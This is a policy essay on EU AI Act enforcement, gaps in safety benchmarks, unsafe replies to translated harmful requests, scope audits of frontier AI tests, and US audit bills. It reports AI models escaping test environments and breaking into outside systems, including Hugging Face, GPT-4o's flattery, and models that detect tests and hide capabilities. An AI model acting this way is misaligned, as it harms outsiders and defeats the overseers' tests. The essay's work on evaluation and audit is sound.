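The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Another developer, xAI, has signed only the safety chapter. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the AI Act, but have to demonstrate their compliance in other ways.

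The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the EU has few people to check developers' tests. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the Code's drafters had called for 100 in the Commission's AI safety unit.

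On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission later asked how both companies had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

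Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

These investigations may depend on whether the Act covers the incidents. Both happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, so legal experts doubt that it applies. If it does not, the EU could punish a company for poorly assessing a model on sale but not for letting an unreleased model attack outsiders.

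Uuk also summarises an open letter from campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament. Its signatories point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results.

### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

Public benchmarks are among the cheapest tests a developer can run. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether these benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities on the Code's lists. They reviewed public documents from five large developers to see which benchmarks the developers reported, and chose five of those benchmarks. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer benchmark that the documents did not mention, to see whether it covered more of the lists.

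Experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, marking every capability and propensity that each question tested. The researchers then compared labels from three language models with the experts' labels and picked the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. The researchers then used it to label all 194,955 questions.

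The last two columns show the share of each benchmark's questions that received each of the two most prominent labels, calculated from the study's counts. A question can have several labels.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Hallucination | Unreliable performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 115,700 | 77% | 24% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 7% | 1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 10,962 | 83% | 7% |
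| Big Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 36% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions | 2,500 | 74% | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 790 | 93% | 7% |
| Average of the six | | 194,955 in total | 61.6% | 31.2% |

Prandi and colleagues describe these averages as shares of only the questions relevant to regulation, but the published figures match shares of all questions in each benchmark.

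No question in the six benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research. None tested collusion or conflict between AI systems. Only five questions were about autonomy, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 about hacking.

### How far the finding holds

The choice of benchmarks made most of these zeros likely. All six consist of questions with set answers, and an exam question about history can't test whether a model would hide its actions from a human monitor. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, some of which are arguably relevant to automating AI research. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that appears in their survey of what OpenAI and Anthropic report, so the figure of 17 weapons questions understates what those two companies disclosed.

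MMLU and BBQ supply 89% of the questions. The averages count each benchmark equally so that these two don't dominate, but this makes the averages sensitive to which benchmarks the researchers picked. Adding a seventh benchmark with only hacking tasks would cut the average for hallucination from 61.6% to about 53%.

The study also counts 115,700 questions in MMLU, although the standard test has only about 14,000. The larger figure matches the full public download, which includes nearly 100,000 training questions from other datasets. About half the questions in the whole study therefore appear to be ones that developers don't use to score their models.

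Some of the labels are applied too broadly. The study counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so it treats most of MMLU as a test of hallucination, although a wrong answer to a chemistry question isn't necessarily made up. In Humanity's Last Exam, 1,852 questions are labelled as tests of hallucination and the same number as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. The exam consists largely of difficult academic questions, so three-quarters of them are unlikely to test for that tendency. The language model may have attached the same group of labels to the same questions.

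The 597 hand-labelled questions were too few to show whether the model recognises rare categories. At the reported rates, a sample of that size would probably contain no questions about hacking or weapons. The high kappa scores therefore add little support for the zeros, though the zeros are still believable given what these benchmarks contain.

The researchers also combined labels to estimate how well the benchmarks cover the Code's four named risks. The estimates are very different if only the most directly relevant labels count.

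| Risk | Coverage according to the study | Questions with the most relevant label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | 17 on weapons |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on hacking |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, 5 on autonomy |

The 88.2% figure comes almost entirely from questions about hallucination and social bias, and it counts a question more than once if it has several of the labels. The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategic and mentions that it may take place over several exchanges, which a quiz about common misconceptions does not test. Harmful manipulation was the one risk the benchmarks seemed to cover well. Since they do not, their coverage is worse than Prandi and colleagues concluded.

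The study's categories nearly match the final Code. It includes 13 of the Code's 14 capability categories, leaving out capabilities that could cause serious and persistent infringements of fundamental rights. It has nine propensities instead of ten because it merges misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values. It also defines "lawlessness" as helping with illegal activities, whereas the Code means a model that itself acts without regard to legal duties. These differences don't affect the categories with no benchmark questions, all of which are in the final Code. But the study describes the lists as things developers must evaluate, while the Code treats them only as possible sources of risk.

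Developers also run dedicated tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour. OpenAI, for example, tests whether its models can help with cyberattacks and bioweapons, and its GPT-6 Astra system card includes alignment evaluations. The six benchmarks contain almost nothing comparable, so the study does not measure what leading developers test.

Prandi and colleagues accept that companies commission specialised evaluations, often in confidence. They reply, fairly, that confidential tests do not help the public hold a company to account. They are also right in their main conclusion that public benchmarks alone cannot demonstrate compliance, which the Code already implies by requiring open-ended testing. The gap in public benchmarks matters most for the "similarly safe or safer" exemption, under which a company may rely on short benchmarks to avoid outside evaluation. If no good benchmark exists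 for evading oversight, equal scores would not rule out that the new model is better at it.

### Unsafe answers in other languages

A test can cover the right harm but leave out many of the people who will use the system. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English-language benchmark, to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model received each request in English and in machine translations into five other languages, and a second model graded the replies.

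Gaikwad dropped the 25 copyright requests because they turned out to measure ability instead of safety. For example, the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba. The remaining 75 were 50 standard requests and 25 "contextual" ones, which come with background text.

| Language | Unsafe replies to standard requests | Unsafe replies to contextual requests | Total |
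|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 50 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 75 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| All except English | 11 of 250 | 24 of 125 | 35 of 375 (9.3%) |

The test found no failures in English, but by the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4%. Gaikwad calculated that a difference as large as the one between English and the other languages would arise by chance about once in 770 experiments. That calculation treats all 450 replies as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests in six languages.

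Comparing each request with its own translation avoids this problem. Eight requests that got a safe reply in English got an unsafe one in Swahili, and none changed in the other direction. If language made no difference, the chance of all eight changing from safe to unsafe would be 1 in 256, the same as a coin landing heads eight times in a row. For Tagalog, which had the fewest failures, the chance is 1 in 32. The difference is therefore probably real for this model and this grader, though its size is very uncertain.

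The grader is a bigger concern. It was a small language model that may be less accurate in Yoruba than in English, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six contextual replies it marked as unsafe. Its errors could push the figures in either direction. Gaikwad considers the results a lower bound because machine translation loses slang and local references that a real user might include. That may be true of the requests, but it doesn't account for grading errors. The experiment also tested only one model, with eight billion parameters, so its rates can't be applied to the much larger models the Code covers.

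Other studies that Gaikwad cites suggest the problem is wider. UbuntuGuard used queries written by 155 African experts and found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. Another study reported up to 195% more safety failures outside English, but it compared conversations of several turns with single English prompts, so some of that increase may come from the length of the conversations.

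### Searching harder within a fixed list

Gaikwad's larger argument concerns automated red-teaming, in which software generates attacks on a model. On several benchmarks, the software finds more weaknesses than human testers do, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad argues that these comparisons measure how thoroughly a tester searches a predetermined list of harms, not whether the list is complete, so they don't support the conclusion some people draw that human testers are becoming unnecessary.

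Suppose a model can cause 50 kinds of harm and the list contains 40 of them. Human testers find 24, or 60% of the list, and an automated search finds 38, or 95%. The automated search has still found only 76% of all the harms, and even a perfect search of the list would find only 80%. Testers who saw the 95% score would have no sign that the list was missing ten harms.

Researchers and regulators in older fields have made the same mistake. Academic cryptographers spent years checking the mathematics of secure systems, but when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation, poor management and human procedures. From 1977 to 1993, US regulators kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so even a well-run trial could give little information about how a drug affected those women. In both fields, more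 tests of the same kind would not have revealed the omission.

The argument is true by definition for a search that cannot go beyond its list. Whether automation could extend the list is an empirical question. Gaikwad accepts that the thesis would fail if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as local evaluators did.

The experiment with Llama did not make that comparison. All of its harmful requests were already in HarmBench, so it revealed a missing test condition (the language) but no missing harm. Once Gaikwad had thought of changing the language, software did nearly all the work, translating, testing and grading in about two hours on an ordinary computer. This suggests that automated tools can explore a gap with little time and computing power after someone has noticed it, and it makes the omission hard for a large developer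 to excuse.

The main reply to Gaikwad is that a list can change, because developers can add harms to their tests when people report them after a release. The Code relies on this process when it requires signatories to consider past incidents and monitor their models in use. The process worked for GPT-4o, whose users exposed its flattery within days, and OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy. Gaikwad accepts that such feedback helps, and points out that an earlier study got unsafe answers from GPT-4 79% of the time in late 2023, compared with 9.3% for Llama in the later study. The two studies used different models and methods, so the drop is weak evidence of progress.

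Feedback depends on who reports harm and whether the reports reach the developer. Incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Suppose a chatbot harms 100 English speakers in one way and 100 Yoruba speakers in another, and the developer adds a test for a harm once it has received five reports of it. If the developer receives reports of 20 of the English speakers' cases but only two of the Yoruba speakers', it will add a test only for the first harm, and updating its tests more often will not change that.

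Gaikwad recommends that benchmark authors state which languages, countries and uses their tests leave out, and that funders pay for regular evaluation by people outside the developers' circles. The Code already gives the AI Office some grounds to ask about language, because signatories must match their tests to a model's expected use. The Code's examples concern tools and software, but a general-purpose model sold throughout the EU will have users across the EU's 24 official languages. A developer that tested for the four named risks only in English would struggle to argue that its tests matched that use.

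## Auditing the scope of frontier AI tests: current proposals

The EU's code requires developers of the most advanced models to bring in outside evaluators, but those evaluators test for risks that the developer has already identified. A scope audit is needed to find out whether the developer missed any. In a scope audit, someone other than the tester checks whether the tests covered the right failures. This differs from an audit of conduct, which checks whether the tester used the version that customers will get, graded the answers correctly and reported all the results.

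CrowdStrike's tests would probably have passed an audit of how they were conducted, because they ran as designed. In New York, the State Comptroller's auditors found faults that the city had missed in bias audits, but like the city, they had no reason to ask about older applicants.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, make a similar distinction between risk assessment, or deciding what to worry about, and evaluation, or testing whether it happens. They point out that both the EU's AI Act and the main US framework for managing AI risk call for evaluation without specifying what a sufficient one contains. A scope auditor therefore rarely has an official list to check the tests against, and has to start from the developer's hazard analysis, if there is one.

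How a developer runs its tests also needs auditing, because it can endanger outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### When the audit is wrong

An audit of a benchmark can contain errors of its own. One common method is to edit the benchmark's questions and watch the scores. A change of layout should leave a score where it was, and a change of meaning should usually move it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, tried this on five safety benchmarks and two small open models, and recorded the mistakes in their own software. They sorted these into five kinds:

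- **Edits that never reached the model.** On two benchmarks, one type of edit left the model's input unchanged every time, which would have made the benchmark look perfectly stable. A check in another part of the software had put the share of such empty edits at under 2%.
- **Answers the software could not read.** It recognised only 44% of one model's answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark and marked the rest wrong.
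- **Scoring that departed from the benchmark's own method.** While repairing the empty edits, the researchers introduced a scorer that looked only at the model's likeliest next words. The measured effect of some edits then fell to exactly zero.
- **Broken pairs.** The software treated a question and its edited version as unrelated, which exaggerated the uncertainty.
- **A measure that did not suit the benchmark.** On BBQ, which tests for social bias, a fair model's answers should stay the same under certain edits. A measure that rewards change therefore penalises a model for being fair.

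Readers could not have spotted any of these from the published figures. The unsuitable measure is the closest to an error of scope, because every calculation can be correct and still measure the wrong thing.

Li and colleagues propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone treats it as confirmed evidence. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but none could have, because two of the checks existed only as proposals. The result therefore reveals little about the benchmarks. The paper is a single case study with 200 questions per benchmark, but it shows that the mistakes these checks target happen in practice and that fixing one can introduce another.

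### What reports leave out

An outsider can't judge a test's scope without knowing what the evaluators did. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard checklist of the context every evaluation report should give. Under each of its six headings, evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings.

The researchers took 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, and scored them from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). They also checked whether 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, provided for reporting under each heading. The last column shows how many did.

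| Heading | What the evaluator should report | Average score of 20 reports | Frameworks, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 | 11 |
| What | The system, the goal, the type of evaluation, and when the results will expire | 1.25 | 15 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 | 13 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 | 2 |
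| Integrity | Who chose and paid the evaluators, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 | 8 |
| Review | Independent checks and a way to correct errors | 1.10 | 16 |

Only seven reports disclosed anything about access or resources, and only three disclosed anything about integrity. Those three mostly described contracts with the people who provided a human baseline, not with the evaluators. Twelve reports stated some assumptions. None stated what would make its results obsolete, such as further training of the model, although developers update models often.

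Staufer and colleagues rated how thoroughly a report described an evaluation, not the evaluation itself, so the relatively good score for "what" gives no reassurance about scope. The pharmacy chain with its 300 questions about adults could fill in every heading honestly and get full marks. A careful reader might notice that the card didn't mention children, but only if they thought to check. A list of failure modes that the company considered and left out would make such gaps much easier to notice. This list is not one of the six headings, though an evaluator could include it among the limitations.

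The researchers also interviewed ten people who design, write or study evaluations. Some said that policymakers lack the time and technical background to read the reports closely, and that other evaluators use the reports more. If so, policymakers will not notice an omission on page 90 of a system card, even though they decide what to do about it.

### Auditors inside the company

Companies in other industries employ internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers what such auditors could examine at an AI developer and describes three levels. The last column of the table below applies each level to test scope.

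| Level | What the auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | A question about scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests of dangerous abilities, refusals and safety filters | Quickly | High | Do the tests cover what this model could do wrong? |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | Moderately | Medium | Would monitoring detect a failure that no test covered? |
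| Governance | Release decisions, oversight and ways to raise concerns | Slowly | Low | Who may leave out a failure mode, and who can overrule them? |

A governance audit can find a gap in test scope without running any tests. In early 2025, for example, an internal auditor at OpenAI could have spent perhaps a day comparing the company's written rules for its models with its list of tests that could block a launch, and found no test for the rule against sycophancy.

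Internal auditors are meant to see whatever they need, including material too sensitive for an outside firm. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists. They also warn that purely annual audits would lag behind releases, citing an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, three releases would be out before the audit. Governance changes more slowly, so an annual check of who decides on test scope could remain valid through several releases if the company kept to the procedure.

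An internal audit can help a board that wants to know about omissions, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe there are none, because the company pays the auditor.

### How much access a scope audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for external audits, each with deeper access than the one below. The levels indicate how confident the auditor can be in the findings, and a confident auditor may still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. The last column is an inference from the access the paper describes.

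| Level | Typical length and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can say about scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Whether the model fails on things the auditor thinks of, but not what the company knew |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, the company's safety case, records of release decisions, past incidents, interviews with staff | Which failure modes the company considered, dropped or had already seen, in the areas sampled |
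| 3, high | Several years, up to several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, including the model's internal workings | How the company sets scope for every release, including models it uses only internally |
| 4, very high | Continuous, also several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Whether the company has hidden a model or a set of results |

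In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 depended on technology that did not yet exist in usable form.

For scope, the important step is from level 1 to level 2. A level 1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements and works mostly by trying out the system. This may well expose an omission, but it cannot show whether the company knew about the failure or had decided not to look for it. Incident records and release decisions can show this, and an auditor can review them without access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which developers guard more closely than any other asset. A company could therefore give a level 1 auditor its hazard list, incident log and reasons for each exclusion,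 and get much of the benefit of level 2 for scope at lower cost.

The auditor also has to decide what the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-behaved flagship product but not a riskier model that the company uses internally. An audit can also go out of date when a system's instructions, filters or tools change, even if the model stays the same. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. For example, a chatbot that refuses harmful requests may still cause harm once it can carry out long chains of actions.

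The proposal suggests a starting list of four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or help with self-harm. It also checks the list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. This was a small audit of the proposal's own scope, and any developer could do the same with its hazard list in a few days, although this method can find only harms that somebody has reported.

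In their assessment, company policies cover social harms only in part, and two US state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't cover them at all. An auditor who checked only for compliance with those two laws would have no reason to test how a chatbot handles conversations about suicide.

### A scope audit of a pharmacy chatbot

Suppose the pharmacy chain extends its chatbot to cover prices and general advice about medicines, runs 5,000 tests and finds no failures. The team matched the mix of test questions to what customers usually ask, and preferred questions that software could grade automatically. The figures are invented.

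| Failure mode | Severity | Conditions tested | Tests | Does a failure block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong price | Mild | Single questions in English | 2,600 | No |
| Omits the advice to take a medicine with food | Mild | Single questions in English | 2,200 | No |
| Gives an adult slightly too high a dose | Moderate | Single questions in English | 200 | Yes |
| Reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms | Severe | None | 0 | There is no test to fail |
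| Forgets a medicine the user mentioned earlier and recommends another that is dangerous with it | Severe | None | 0 | There is no test to fail |

An audit of conduct finds nothing wrong, because the company ran the tests on the right version, graded them accurately and reported every result. By the rule of three, it can say that the failure rate on questions like these is very probably below one in 1,600. But 4,800 of the 5,000 tests (96%) concern the two mild failure modes, and their results put no limit on the rate of the two severe ones. Only the other 200 tests could have stopped the release.

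Tests exist for three of the five failure modes, so coverage is 60%. If a mild failure counts as 1 point, a moderate one as 10 and a severe one as 1,000, the tests cover 12 of 2,012 points, or 0.6%. The weights are a judgement, but any weights that treat a poisoned child as far worse than a wrong price will give similarly low coverage.

How would an auditor discover the two empty rows, given that the company's own list might not include them? Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from the country's AI safety institute, suggests several useful questions. Evaluators should ask what a system can do and how each feature could fail, what the impact would be, which risks the safeguards don't address, and what happens if the safeguards themselves fail. With a few additions, the audit might go like this:

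1. **Who uses the chatbot, and how could each use go wrong?** The auditor asks a pharmacist, who brings up children's weights almost at once. For a medicine dosed at 10 mg per kilogram, a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kg) should get 200 mg. A chatbot that reads 44 as kilograms will recommend 440 mg.
2. **What has already gone wrong?** The complaints log contains a report from a branch. A customer said she took a blood thinner, and four messages later the chatbot recommended a painkiller that can cause bleeding in people who take one.
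3. **What did the company decide not to test, who decided, and why?** A product manager read that report and postponed tests of longer conversations because of their cost. Nobody wrote down any decision about children's weights.
4. **What do the safeguards miss?** A filter sends any message containing "child" or "baby" to a human pharmacist. "My son weighs 44 pounds" gets past it.
5. **Which failures would be unacceptable whatever the overall score?** Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators identify these, and that the company fix and retest any that occur. The pharmacy chain has no such list.

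The company knew about the forgotten medicine and chose not to test for it. It didn't know about the confusion over weights, but a reasonable search would have found it.

The company could cover both with the same 5,000 tests by running 900 on each mild failure mode, 200 on adult doses and 1,500 on each severe failure mode. Clean results would put an upper bound of about 0.33% on each mild failure rate, instead of 0.12% and 0.14%, a difference that hardly matters for prices. The upper bound on each severe rate would be 0.2%. That may still be too high, because if 2,000 parents a month gave a weight in pounds, a rate of 0.2% would mean four dangerous answers a month. The company would do better to make the chatbot ask for the unit and repeat the weight back in both units, and then test that.

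At the end, the auditor should write a statement short enough for a busy official to read. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit report should name the risks assessed, any exclusions and the reason for each, such as limited resources or refused access. If the company released the chatbot without further tests, the statement might read:

> The company ran 5,000 tests on version 3 of its chatbot and found no failures. All were single questions in English, 4,800 about prices and food advice and 200 about doses for adults. No test covered doses for children, or dangerous combinations of medicines that a customer mentions in separate messages. An error in either case could kill someone. The company had received a report of a dangerous combination but postponed testing because of cost. It had not considered confusion between pounds and kilograms. The results do not support using the chatbot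 to advise on children's doses or on combining medicines. The auditor saw the hazard list, the complaints log and all test results, and interviewed two pharmacists. This statement expires if the company changes the model, its instructions or its filter.

### Objections and replies

A leading AI developer can afford a level 2 audit at $1 million or more, but the price would make no sense for a small company with a chatbot. A small company can begin with reading and interviewing, which made up most of the work in the pharmacy example. For a large developer, an audit is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. A $1 million audit that cut the chance of a $200 million disaster by one percentage point would prevent $2 million of harm on average. Nobody can estimate such a reduction accurately, so the calculation mostly shows how small it can be and still justify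 the price. Fuller reporting also takes time from auditors who are already short of it, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge.

The tests an auditor recommends may cost more than the audit, especially if the company has to replace 1,500 tests about prices with tests of long conversations.

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A list of untested attacks would help an attacker, and a test of knowledge about bioweapons may contain some of that knowledge. In other industries, companies preparing for a merger let a separate "clean team" read confidential files in an isolated environment. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, with a full report for the board and sometimes the regulator, and a shorter one for the public.

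Most of a scope statement is not sensitive. The pharmacy chain can say that it ran no tests on children's doses without publishing its test questions. For the most dangerous subjects, the public may have to accept an auditor's statement of whether it was satisfied with the scope after examining it. That is weaker evidence than a published scope statement, and its value depends heavily on who the auditor is.

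An auditor who is paid by the company it audits, and wants to be hired again, has a reason to please that company even if the contract forbids payment by result. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals their auditors had failed to prevent, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

The temptation is worse for scope than for conduct. Suppose two firms bid for the pharmacy's audit. One would interview pharmacists and look for missing tests, and the other would check the existing 5,000. The second firm is cheaper and almost certain to deliver a clean report without saying anything false. A company that chooses its auditor can therefore also choose the audit's scope.

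Disclosure, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company would help. So would a public body that can inspect auditors and revoke their accreditation, as the United States has for the auditors of listed companies. But the company would still be able to choose its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, and would require that auditors at level 3 be paid by someone other than the company. For scope, that requirement should arguably apply sooner. Until then, auditors should be free to widen an audit once it has begun, and should report any refusal by the company.

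If auditors publish what they will test, developers can prepare their models for those tests and neglect everything else. The public should want some of this preparation. For example, if a pharmacy reads that auditors check whether systems confuse pounds with kilograms, and fixes that problem in its own system, its customers are safer. Preparation is harmful when a developer trains its model on the test questions themselves, so that the model passes without having improved.

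Auditors can publish the failure modes they test for and keep the test questions private. Brundage and colleagues add that companies should promise not to train on test material, and that auditors can plant marked data in it to detect whether they did. Auditors can also keep some failure modes private. Suppose an auditor has a private list of 50, and a developer has neglected ten of them. If the auditor picks five at random for each audit, the chance of testing at least one neglected failure mode is about 69%. The developer can't predict which five will be picked, so it has a reason to work on all of them. Someone else needs to check the private list, since auditors can overlook failure modes too.

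A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do, so even a test that covers every failure that matters can still give a false result. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at level 2 to investigate this behaviour with some access to the model's internal workings. Singapore AISI recommends test environments that closely copy real use, including memory and connected tools, which should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

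The objection is a good reason to distrust clean results, but it counts against tests rather than scope audits. The auditor found the two empty rows in the pharmacy's table by reading records and talking to people, and a model can't conceal a missing test. The scope statement should also treat the model's suspicion that it is being tested as one of the test conditions. Readers need to know if the testers never checked whether the model could tell a test from real use.

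### Who would set the scope under the US bills

In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter from a coalition of organisations to the leaders of the US Senate, asking for a law that would require independent audits and have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. By early December, Congress had three serious proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to establish a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The last column is an inference from how each bill divides the work.

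| Bill | Who would test | Federal control | Who would probably set the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet standards that the government sets | Mainly the government |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before release | The regulator, through what it demands before approving a model |
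| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Developers and verifiers to a larger extent |

The SAFE AI Act would do most to separate the choice of tests from the developer's interests. Evaluators working inside a developer could see its incident records and ask why it had dropped a failure mode from its tests, and they would not depend on it for their next contract. The risk is that the government would fix a list of tests that misses something important, as New York's did when it left age out of its bias audits. Government evaluators would need the freedom to test for failures that the standards do not mention and the expertise to think of them. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough such people, and prefer private auditors under public supervision.

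Under the MONITOR Act, whether test scope was audited would depend largely on how the regulator used its power of approval. The regulator would in effect be conducting scope audits if it asked for a list of untested failure modes with every application, but if it asked only for passing results, it would be relying on whoever had picked the tests to have chosen the right ones.

The FRONTIER Act leaves the most room for narrow scopes. The original bill required large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, according to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. If an auditor only checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, the developer has set the scope. An independent verifier could correct this if the law or the regulator required it to question the framework too.

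None of these bills will soon settle what auditors should examine. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will start work before Congress has decided the scope of their audits, so their contracts with the developers will set it unless the White House does.
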